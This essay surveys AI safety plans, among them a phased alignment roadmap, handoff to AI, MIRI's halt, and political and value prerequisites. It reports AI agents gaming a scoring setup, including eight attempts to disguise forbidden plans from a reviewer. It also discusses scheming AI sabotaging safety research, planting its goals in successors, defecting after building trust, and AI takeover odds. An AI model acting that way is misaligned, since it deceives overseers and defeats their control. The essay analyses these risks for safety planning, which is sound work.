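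An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes a similar starting point, which it calls "putting up bumpers", after the barriers that keep bowling balls out of the gutter. A developer would build many largely independent ways to detect and correct misalignment in a model. The first attempt to align the model could then fail, as long as the developer noticed in time to fix it.

Programmers have solved a similar circular problem with compilers, which translate source code into instructions a machine can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it translates. They start with a simple version written in another language and use it to build the next one. But in 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler with a hidden backdoor could insert the backdoor into every later compiler built with it, even if the new source code was clean. Programmers can detect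 this by also building the compiler with an unrelated one and comparing the results. AI developers have no comparison as exact, because two separately trained models will differ even if neither has a hidden flaw, and they may share the same faults.

Using grades avoids the circularity only if people can tell when an AI has moved up a grade. That gets harder towards the end, when people must decide whether to stop checking an AI, based partly on research by AI systems.

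### The roadmap's four phases

Greenblatt and Larsen describe the roadmap as a very rough draft. They wrote it for a company that is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals, with leaders who would accept a costly delay to reduce the risk of AI taking over. They call this situation Plan C, which requires much less help from governments than Plan A.

| Phase | When it begins | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
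| Preparation | Already under way | Develops safeguards, tests and research methods while AI is too weak to be a major danger by itself |
| Mitigation | AI makes the labour of AI research more than three times as productive | Guards against scheming and gets as much safety work as possible out of the AI |
| Pause | AI is capable enough for a handoff, whether or not it is aligned | Stops raising general capabilities and spends most of its lead making the AI trustworthy |
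| Post-handoff | The company deliberately hands over | Lets AI build its successors, deal with outside threats and decide strategy |

Kwa's estimate that coding agents had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output suggests that the preparation phase may have been nearly over by late 2026. From the mitigation phase onwards, Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that an AI would secretly give its own goals to the models it helps build. Next, they worry that it would sabotage safety research to stop people from discovering that it was misaligned. These dangers are hard to avoid because the company needs AI to build models and do safety research.

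The threshold for the pause is the lowest level of general ability that would be enough for a handoff if the AI were also aligned and the company had fixed any narrow weaknesses. At a minimum, the AI must be able to automate AI research and the continuing technical work on safety. A badly misaligned model can still cross the threshold. Larsen is 80 per cent confident that AI would by then speed up AI research by a factor of between 5 and 100. The range is so wide partly because AI may be slow to learn the conceptual work that safety research needs, and by the time it does, it could be far better than people at everything else.

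Greenblatt and Larsen argue that the company should pause at the handoff threshold, the point at which AI can do the research needed to prepare for the handoff. The company's lead is short, so it has time for only one substantial pause and should take it when each month will produce the most safety research. That favors waiting for more capable AI, because it works faster and researchers can learn more by studying a more powerful system. Going past the threshold would add little, they argue, because people would have to hold the AI back until they understood its results.

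One of Greenblatt's estimates can be used to gauge what the company gains by waiting. He assumes that if AI speeds up AI research by a factor of *x*, it speeds up safety research by about *x*^0.6, because safety work is harder to check. If AI research goes three times as fast, safety research then goes about 1.9 times as fast (3^0.6), and if AI research goes fifteen times as fast, safety research goes about 5.1 times as fast. A five-month pause would produce about 10 months' worth of ordinary safety research at the lower speed-up and 25 months' worth at the higher one.

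A reader who summarized the roadmap noticed that the argument needs another premise, which Greenblatt and Larsen don't state explicitly. They must assume that, with the expected safeguards, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) before the handoff threshold is fairly low compared with the risk beyond it. Otherwise, the company might not survive long enough to use its pause.

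Even this premise may not justify continuing to the threshold. The company should compare the risk added by continuing from an earlier stopping point to the threshold with the risk avoided through the extra research. If continuing adds two percentage points of risk and the extra research later removes only one, the company should stop earlier, however dangerous the world beyond the threshold is. OpenAI's failures to contain its agents in the summer of 2026 didn't cause a catastrophe, but they are a reason to expect continuing to be riskier than a plan that assumes well-run safeguards would suggest.

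Greenblatt and Larsen would change when the pause happens in some circumstances. A company with an unusually large lead could stop earlier and still have enough time at the threshold. If Chinese developers were progressing mainly by stealing the company's models, it would lose almost nothing by slowing down early. A company could also go beyond the threshold if people could still control smarter AI and get more useful research out of it. In a desperate situation, Greenblatt and Larsen would consider dropping the safeguards early, betting that the AI wasn't scheming, and using the effort to prepare the handoff instead.

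### What happens at the handoff

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt defines deferring to AI as letting it do virtually all the work of developing more capable and aligned successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. He thinks this is safest when the AI is only slightly more capable than the minimum required. The AI doesn't need to be perfect by then, but it must be good enough to make its successors more aligned, wiser and more competent than itself. Its faults should then shrink with each generation, but they could grow if the AI falls short of that standard.

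The company must also keep part of its lead for after the handoff, since its rivals will still be racing. The AI might share with them a method of alignment that takes few resources, stay ahead of them, help bring about regulation that stops them, or sabotage them. The roadmap therefore leaves much of the political problem to the AI. Other governments might strongly object to an American company's AI deciding whether to sabotage its competitors, even if the AI were perfectly aligned with the company.

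Greenblatt and Larsen write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", because a few months and limited resources are not enough to make it safe. They recommend the plan for a company in that position, but expect real companies to act much less reasonably. They think companies will probably raise capabilities too fast but formally hand over control too late, so that AI takes control in practice once people can no longer follow what is happening.

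A company could also stop developing more capable models and let its rivals overtake it. It could then put all its resources into safety research and offer the results to whoever was in the lead. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that any chief executive would agree to this, but say the choice could seem obviously right in hindsight.

The risk depends heavily on political support. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the chance of AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to prevent it. Plan A would give researchers years rather than months. It would also let more people help, because its publishing rule would accelerate safety science, as 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains. The roadmap's poor odds are therefore a reason not to rush this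 work, but not necessarily a reason to avoid using AI for it.

### Why MIRI doesn't trust the help

MIRI wants a halt mainly because its researchers think AI developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI have long argued that AI can't provide the solution, because an AI weak enough to be safe could run experiments but couldn't work out how to align a superintelligence. An AI capable of working that out, they argue, would probably also understand its developers well enough to mislead them.

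They also think people couldn't recognise a good solution. Experts have disagreed for years about which approaches to alignment are promising. If developers reward an AI for theories that experts like, it may learn to write persuasive theories instead of correct ones.

A reader in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* cited an example from AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario. An AI called Agent-4 takes about two months to work out how to align its successor, Agent-5, to Agent-4 itself. This fictional example illustrates why an AI able to solve alignment won't necessarily solve it for us.

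Good behaviour on smaller jobs also may not show that an AI can be trusted with larger ones. In the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, one participant imagined an AI that planned to do its six-month research tasks safely, then defect when it was put in charge of creating its successor. The participant thought developers might be able to detect such a plan. They could also give the research to a varied group of AI models that were likely to fail in different ways and could notice each other's failures. This would help less if similar training had given all the models the same fault.

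The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will be able to do the research needed for a handoff before it becomes too capable for people to control with practical measures. Greenblatt and Larsen expect that it will, although they say they are uncertain. If they are right, there is a range of capability in which untrusted AI can safely do the research. MIRI's argument implies that no such range exists, or that it is too narrow for a company to stop increasing its AI's capability within it.

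### What happened when AI systems tried to do the research

Two studies published in August 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.8 different kinds of research to do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether the model could mitigate ten faults that researchers already know how to measure. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

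For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then used the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could read each other's results and try again, but weren't allowed to use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

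The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 was scored at one half, because it achieved 0.3 of the possible 0.6 improvement. Chen and colleagues combined these scores across benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that achieved nothing on one benchmark got zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

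The agents improved on all ten faults. For every fault, their highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the faults. The researchers spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and took 6.4 hours on average. But the humans couldn't see their results and try again, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky. The comparison is better evidence that AI can search through many ideas quickly than that it has better ideas. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results, which suggests that they didn't need people to choose the direction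 of this kind of work.

The plans need an AI to align a more capable one, and one experiment came close to this. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version it produced scored 65 per cent on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit used for the final score. Sonnet and the agents in the main experiment were also commercial products that Anthropic had already aligned well enough for ordinary use.

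Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. The agents and the reviewer that confirmed the cases were all Opus 4.8, so the figure might leave out tricks that one copy of the model would miss in another. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

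Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model questions with no score to improve. They used the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data expects.

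The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running itself, and further credits for experiments. Researchers from the original teams graded its papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agent did nearly all the engineering without help, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. It did much worse at deciding what to investigate and when to change its approach. For the personas question, it planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after 5. For the question about tables, it tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. It used less than half its budget on each question.

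The agent also got AI reviews of its drafts, and these reviews contained many of the objections that the human experts later made. It responded mostly by narrowing its claims and adding caveats instead of designing better research. The AI reviewer that the agent ran itself never accepted a draft, but both papers were poor, so nobody could tell whether that reviewer would recognise a good paper.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. The study covers only two questions, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Developers have also released stronger models since. But Opus 4.8 beat human proposals in one study, where it could get a score after half an hour of training, and failed in the other, where it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. Much of the research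 needed for a handoff looks more like the NeurIPS questions.

### Work that people can't check

Neither study tested AI on work that people can't check. Chen and colleagues used benchmarks to check the AI's work, and Kirgis and colleagues used experts who had spent months on the same questions. Before a handoff, a company would have to know whether a superintelligence would remain aligned after many generations of AI had redesigned it, which no benchmark measures and no expert knows. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, where mistaken human judgement could let an AI's errors through.

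Greenblatt and Larsen suggest some approximations. Developers could remove a discovery from an AI's training data and see whether the AI makes it again, or ask it to reproduce unpublished work on alignment theory. They could have it design a rocket without running any tests, then build the rocket and see whether it flies. They could give it only what people knew in 2005 and see whether its ideas about AI strategy make sense in retrospect. In each case the task is hard for the AI to check, but people can judge the result afterwards.

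These tests would show whether an AI had good judgement in some difficult fields, but not whether it would use that judgement honestly on a question nobody could check later. An AI that was waiting for the handoff would have strong reason to build up an excellent record first. Researchers therefore need some other evidence that the AI isn't scheming before they run the tests, and that evidence may depend partly on research done by AIs.

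Competence could be a problem even for a well-meaning AI. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader objected that Plan A's superintelligent advisers can settle hard questions of philosophy, but the plan doesn't explain how they became good at it. One of the scenario's writers agreed that this might be very difficult and might not happen by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The writer hopes that under Plan A, many people would have years to make progress using roughly human-level AI.

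Supervised AI systems can do alignment research that people are able to check, even before alignment is fully solved, so this research avoids the circular problem of needing aligned AI to solve alignment. The problem remains for the decision to hand the research over to AI, which depends on evidence that nobody yet knows how to obtain.

### Could people become smarter first?

If people can't judge the research, one possible response is to make people more capable. A reader in the same discussion proposed this as the main use for the time gained by a halt to AI. Enhancement would come first, and the smarter people would then decide what to do about AI. The reader suggested that alignment might be as far beyond us as a Moon landing was beyond the ancient Greeks. In the reader's view, if everyone's IQ were three standard deviations (45 points) higher, people would probably have options that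 nobody today has thought of, and they might choose to delay superintelligence for much longer.

Kokotajlo replied that enhancement was one of several ways to prepare the world better, along with improving public reasoning and developing tools such as reliable lie detectors. He also thought enhancement could do harm. Enhanced people might race to superintelligence faster, and many of those racing today are already very intelligent. He could also imagine brain implants making their users slightly insane while a safer version was still in development.

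When the reader explained that the proposal was to enhance almost everyone, Kokotajlo objected to the timing, because either governments would have to require the technology or the culture would have to change until most parents wanted it. He thought a rise of 45 points across the population would take at least about 40 years, and was unlikely even after 60 years with a complete ban on AI development.

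That answers the reader's version of the proposal well, but alignment research might need only a few thousand exceptional people. Even so, if the first genetically enhanced children were born in 2030, they would be 25 in 2055. A halt with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year has only about a 28 per cent chance of lasting 25 years, rising to about 60 per cent if the yearly chance of collapse is 2 per cent. Enhancement is therefore a plausible first step for people who expect a halt to last, but a poor one for those who share Lifland's view that a deal would be fragile.

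Enhancing adults would be quicker if it worked. But one of the people behind a well-known proposal to do it by gene editing commented in the thread that the proposal had been far too optimistic and would need major breakthroughs. Kokotajlo doesn't expect brain implants to add three or four standard deviations.

The roadmap includes a different route, whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. It very tentatively estimates that this could take three to five years with powerful AI and perhaps trillions of dollars. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that it might be better to first use supervised AI to find out how to prevent scheming, then use AI that isn't scheming to develop the emulations. This reverses the reader's order, since AI would help to enhance people before people had solved alignment. But the AI would have to do less than in a handoff,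 because human minds running at the speed of AI could make the judgements that nobody else can check. Greenblatt and Larsen consider this route almost hopeless for a company with a few months' lead, but under Plan A, researchers might have enough time to try it.

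## Which prerequisites do the plans leave unargued, and where do they contradict each other?

Years of supervised research, or of work on brain emulation, would be possible only if governments agreed to a long delay and kept to it, so the technical steps depend on political ones. The plans argue at length about chips and inspections but mostly take four other prerequisites for granted: governments willing to act, enough time, a test for ending each phase, and some agreement on whose values advanced AI should serve.

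### Who supplies the political will?

Plan A starts when an American president proposes a deal to China. According to *Introducing Plan A*, America in the scenario "makes only good choices", while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when doing so benefits them. Scott Alexander acknowledges that America is wise "by narrative fiat" and calls the scenario "a crazy thing to try releasing".

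Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, explains that Plan A is written as a story because Thomas Larsen and his colleagues believe most AI policy proposals prove implausible when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed, and they wanted to test their own. They worked hard to make China's agreement believable, but they exempted the American government from the test. They know how much this matters, because they put the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15 per cent and the chance of a race at 25 to 50 per cent. The list of criticisms in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* also begins with "America would never do it".

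Alexander returns to the question of political will in the 2030s, when the plan requires large reforms. He says the team's "excuse" is that AI forecasting tools could convince voters and politicians that certain policies would work. The tools might help with later steps, but governments would have to choose the deal before the tools had earned much trust.

MIRI expects a crisis, public pressure or better-informed policymakers to create the political will for a deal. But a crisis can make governments either more or less willing to cooperate. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both the United States and the Soviet Union fear a war, so within ten months they agreed to set up a hotline and partially ban nuclear tests. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans mainly feared the Soviet Union, so the United States built missiles faster. An AI disaster that looked like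 a Chinese attack could therefore make a deal less likely.

*A Narrow Path* lists measures that countries "should implement immediately" and says what they would achieve "with correct execution". The blogger starship006 (2024) objected that its safety conditions are fairly costly and that the measures needed to meet them would probably be unpopular. ControlAI is trying to build support for them by campaigning among lawmakers. Larsen's team has made a similar effort. Hamamoto reports that the team published a one-page policy summary in September 2026 and that Daniel Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

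Adopting these plans requires political will, but governments can prepare them without it. Officials can draft a law or train inspectors before a majority wants either, which lets a government act faster while the public is still focused on a crisis.

### How long is long enough?

A Narrow Path aims for a response that "actually solves the problem for at least 20 years". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects a halt of "potentially decades". MIRI's researchers argue that because nobody knows how hard alignment is, states should prepare for a long pause and shorten it if they can. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, they say, but it might also be too short. A defender of Plan A accepted only that a halt might need to last decades, and complained that this reasoning blurs the difference between that claim and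 the claim that it must.

The intended length also affects how strict the rules must be from the first day. One reader thought MIRI's limit of 16 H100 chips for an unmonitored site was too low. The largest training runs took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Sixteen chips, each running at half its full speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, would need 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or nearly 2,000 years, to do the same. The reader wanted small clusters to need 50 years to reach that level even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, which gave a limit of 64 chips.

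If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the rate MIRI cites, they will be ten times as efficient in just over two years, so the allowance for better algorithms is far too small. After ten years, 64 chips could match that training run in about three days, if they had enough memory. Progress would presumably be slower during a halt, but nobody knows by how much. A planner who promises 20 years is therefore also forecasting how fast algorithms will improve.

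Plan A would replace the race with "roughly a decade of slower, transparent development", as Rodriguez and Cox put it in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Alexander gives reasons for not taking longer, such as the fragility of treaties, but these don't show that the work can be finished in that time. Even in the scenario, the plan succeeds "only in the nick of time".

The defender of Plan A said a team had played several war games about deals of this kind, and that the deals often broke down. This is weak evidence that such agreements would not last long, because players lose nothing real when a deal fails. The same person was trying to survey respected thinkers on how the chance of solving alignment rises with each year of delay. All the plans need that estimate, because without it ControlAI and MIRI can ask for more time than any agreement will last, and Plan A can ask for less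 time than the research needs.

### Who says that a phase is over?

In A Narrow Path, Phase 1 is meant to produce an oversight system "that does not collapse over time". Confirming this would take a long time, so a government that wanted to begin Phase 2 would need an earlier sign. It could check whether the system had survived a change of leadership in the main countries, or whether inspectors had caught a serious violation and the offender had stopped.

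Sam Bowman warns in *The Checklist* that his second chapter will probably begin "gradually and somewhat ambiguously". The handoff threshold in the AI 2040 alignment roadmap is meant to be more exact, but *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* calls the roadmap's explanation for stopping there "pretty fuzzy". A company also can't fix the threshold in advance, because it depends on how good AI turns out to be at safety research.

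Under the conditional treaty from the Existential Risk Observatory, AI safety institutes would call the pause once they found the risks unacceptable. That decision depends on how much danger to tolerate as well as on findings about a model, so two institutes could agree on every test result and still disagree about the pause. The treaty would need a rule for that case, such as letting any one major institute start a pause and requiring several to end it.

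MIRI's report describes how states could carry out a ban that lasts until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with "strong public buy-in". Under the report's draft agreement, the Executive Council decides unanimously, so either the United States or China could prolong the halt. But Article XV lets a state withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that year, the other members may act to ensure that the withdrawing state doesn't keep the means to pursue superintelligence, and that state must cooperate. In practice, the more impatient government could force a decision within a year.

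Critics say MIRI's draft has no exit plan. One reader replied that the international body could judge safety cases once people began producing credible ones, and that a more specific plan today would be pretence. The defender of Plan A answered that once the body started approving AI development, the world would be "basically just back in the plan A regime".

Leaving the technical test to people who will know more is reasonable, but governments can already decide the procedure: who must prove what, who votes, and what happens if the vote is split. This will probably be easier before anyone knows which company or country stands to gain from the answer.

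### Whose values should the AI serve?

Alexander says an aligned AI could follow government orders, follow the general will of humanity, or search for moral truths itself. He expects each country to give its own values to its AIs, or to leave the choice of values to companies and individuals. The AIs would then settle their conflicts by "incomprehensible economic bargaining among themselves".

Parties can bargain without agreeing on values, but the outcome depends on what each party brings to the bargain. Hamamoto reports that in the scenario every American adult receives a dividend of $45,000 in 2032, rising to about $1 million in 2035. People outside the United States receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, so the ratio grows from about 38:1 to about 110:1. Larsen and his colleagues call this unequal split "a concession to political reality" and don't consider it fair.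 If bargaining power followed income, most of humanity would have little influence over the result.

Disagreement about values also affects much earlier steps. Some people in these debates think a superintelligence run by China would be dramatically worse than one run by a democracy, which gives them a reason to race. The defender of Plan A agreed it would be worse but would make concessions to China to improve the chance of solving alignment.

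A Narrow Path says a good future "requires us to be in control of that which we create", which leaves open who "us" includes. Bowman would leave the largest decisions to legitimate institutions, some of which don't exist yet. In an AI Futures Project discussion, one of the scenario's writers said people should mostly hand such questions to AI systems by the end of Plan A. The same writer conceded that AI might not become good enough at philosophy by default.

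According to Hamamoto, Eli Lifland thinks Plan A would have a 72 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and a 42 per cent chance of leading to a great future. If every great future also avoids a takeover, solving alignment would not be enough, because about four in ten of the futures that avoid a takeover (30 ÷ 72) still go badly or only moderately well. Disputes about values can't account for all of these, since a small group could also seize power, or people could make poor use of what they have.

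Before people hand over so much that they could no longer shut the AI systems down, they need at least an accepted procedure for changing what the systems value, because they may have no way to impose one afterwards. Earlier in the scenario, they can use AI for research, and even give it control of nuclear weapons, without first agreeing on values. For the weapons, it might be enough to agree on a few prohibitions, such as no launch on the orders of somebody attempting a coup.

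### Where the plans contradict each other

Two further proposals complicate the dispute about who should act first. In an example from Keep the Future Human, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the US government asks companies to stop any new training run above 10^27 FLOP. The request covers every company based in the United States, doing business there or using American-made chips. The government then urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift its pause if they refuse. MIRI argues in a separate post that a halt can work even if some countries don't join, as long as the coalition behind it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

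| Question | One answer | The opposite answer | The beliefs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts first? | ControlAI: individual countries, then a treaty | Plan A: the US and China together | Whether rivals would follow a country that stops or overtake it |
| Should AI development stop before AI can do research? | MIRI: yes, before | Plan A: no, only at the level of top human experts | Whether people can control AI that is capable enough to help; how long a halt would last |
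| Should companies publish AI research? | Plan A: yes, apart from model weights | MIRI: no, if it leads towards superintelligence | Whether openness speeds up discovery; whether outsiders need the details to judge safety |

If a treaty were impossible without national limits, and national limits were impossible without a treaty, no country could ever have either. So at least one of the two claims must be false, and both may be. Aguirre's revocable pause is one way out, because the United States could stop first without committing to stay behind. MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, which suggests how long such a pause could last. A three-month pause would use up some of the American lead, while a year-long pause would test whether China was willing to stop too.

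The plans disagree less about when to stop than the table suggests. Plan A and MIRI's draft both begin by counting chips and halting large training runs, but they differ over what should follow. One reader argued that a full shutdown is Plan A plus two or three steps, so governments that had carried out all of Plan A could probably carry out those steps too.

Defenders of Plan A and of MIRI's agreement disagree about what alignment research needs. A defender of Plan A said that besides time, researchers benefit from computing power, money and smarter AI systems, which they can use as assistants and study in experiments. A defender of MIRI's agreement replied that researchers who were stuck could ask its international body for more computing power. If the body often approved such requests, the two plans would become alike. Whether it should approve them depends on whether AI that is useful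 for the hardest research would still be controllable, which experiments have not settled.

Plan A and MIRI's draft disagree about publishing, though both allow some research and ban some. Under Plan A, companies publish first, and governments ban what turns out to be dangerous. Article VIII of MIRI's draft restricts several areas in advance, including training spread across many sites, more efficient AI chips, and methods that greatly reduce the computing power needed for superintelligence. The international body could place research under review or forbid it. MIRI cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain nuclear information was secret from the moment somebody produced it.

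A critic of Plan A argued that AI advanced mainly because researchers shared their discoveries, and cited the Google paper that introduced the transformer, which OpenAI and Anthropic later relied on. This is a good reason to doubt that compulsory publication would slow discovery. But MIRI's alternative requires officials to recognise dangerous research before it spreads, and a member of MIRI's team admitted that "we don't have good answers" about the details.

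A mixed rule seems better than either default. Companies could publish their safety tests and a description of what they train their models to do, but show only inspectors from both countries the methods that save large amounts of computing power. Outsiders could then check many safety claims without hidden projects getting the most useful discoveries. Either government could still secretly use what its inspectors had learned.

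### How the chances combine

A plan whose steps must all succeed is less likely to work than any one of them. The chance of overall success is the product of the chances of the individual steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(all succeed) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × …

If a plan has six steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent. If each step also has a fallback that works half the time when the step fails, the chance for each step rises to 90 per cent and the chance for all six to 0.9^6, or about 53 per cent.

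Fallbacks help most at the step most likely to fail. Suppose five steps each have a 95 per cent chance of success and the sixth has only 30 per cent. The chance that all six succeed is then about 23 per cent. A fallback that rescues half the failures of the weakest step would raise this to about 50 per cent, while similar fallbacks for all five of the other steps would raise it only to 26 per cent.

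A fallback is much less useful if it can fail for the same reason as the original step. Plan S, the complete halt, needs the cooperation of the same two governments as Plan A, so it would be a poor fallback if the deal behind Plan A collapsed. It would be a better one if the deal held but containment failed.

These sums are easy to misuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look very unlikely by dividing it into many stages, giving each a moderate chance and multiplying the chances together. In one of his examples, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50 per cent each, Trump's chance came to about 2 per cent, but he won the nomination the next year.

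Yudkowsky identifies three errors behind such results. People forget that success at early stages is evidence about later ones. For example, a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than people first thought. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100 per cent, even when that is justified, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome.

All three errors could distort an estimate for Plan A. If the United States and China had signed a deal and found nearly all the chips, they would have shown determination, which would make the next steps more likely. The third error is the easiest to illustrate because Larsen's team estimated the odds of several plans. For each plan, the table combines the midpoint of the five authors' range with Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if the United States attempts that plan.

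| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of a great future if tried | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a verified deal with China | 9% | 42% | 3.8 points |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects | 11.5% | 25% | 2.9 points |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 16.5% | 25% | 4.1 points |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 15% | 20% | 3.0 points |
| D: race | 37.5% | 10% | 3.8 points |

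The total is about 18 per cent, more than four times Plan A's contribution. It excludes the remaining 10 per cent or so, which covers other possibilities, including Plan S.

By the table's figures, winning political support for Plan A would help more than three times as much as an equal improvement in its design. Moving ten percentage points of probability from a race to Plan A would raise the overall chance of success by 10% × (42% − 10%), or 3.2 points. Raising Plan A's own chance of success by ten points would raise the overall chance by only 9% × 10%, or 0.9 points.

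Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his precise numbers, which imply a 28 per cent chance of AI takeover under Plan A, four times Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 7 per cent. But the comparison between support and design would hold for a wide range of figures, because Plan A is so unlikely to happen.

### Planning for a failed assumption

Analysts at the research organisation RAND, led by James Dewar, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The method suits AI safety plans because it doesn't require anyone to put a probability on each step. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, then pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan would have to change substantially if they failed) and vulnerable (plausible events could make them fail within the life of the plan). For each of these, they choose signposts that would warn of failure,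 shaping actions that make failure less likely, and hedging actions that prepare for it.

Plan A claims that a joint deal must come before a slowdown, which assumes that China would agree to the deal. Alexander expects China to agree partly because it is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". Without China, the plan becomes one of its less promising alternatives. But Chinese companies could catch up, or the government could decide that the country no longer depended on American chips, and either would give China less reason to agree.

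Two signposts are how long Chinese companies take to match the best American models and how many advanced chips China makes domestically. These aren't enough on their own, because if the American lead disappeared, the United States would become more interested in a deal and China less interested. Analysts should therefore also watch what the two governments do, such as whether they exchange useful information through their new channel for AI incidents.

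American negotiators could offer China benefits it would still want if it caught up, such as protection against accidents in American laboratories and a guaranteed share of the wealth from advanced AI. They could also make the offer early. Plan A has the president wait until 2029, but if China's interest depends on being behind, China could catch up and lose interest during the wait.

The United States could hedge against China refusing a deal by preparing measures it can take alone. Hamamoto reports that the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026, a month after Plan A. Congress could pass such rules before any deal. The United States could then slow its own companies for as long as its lead allowed, even if China refused to sign. If China did sign, American regulators would already know what those companies were training.
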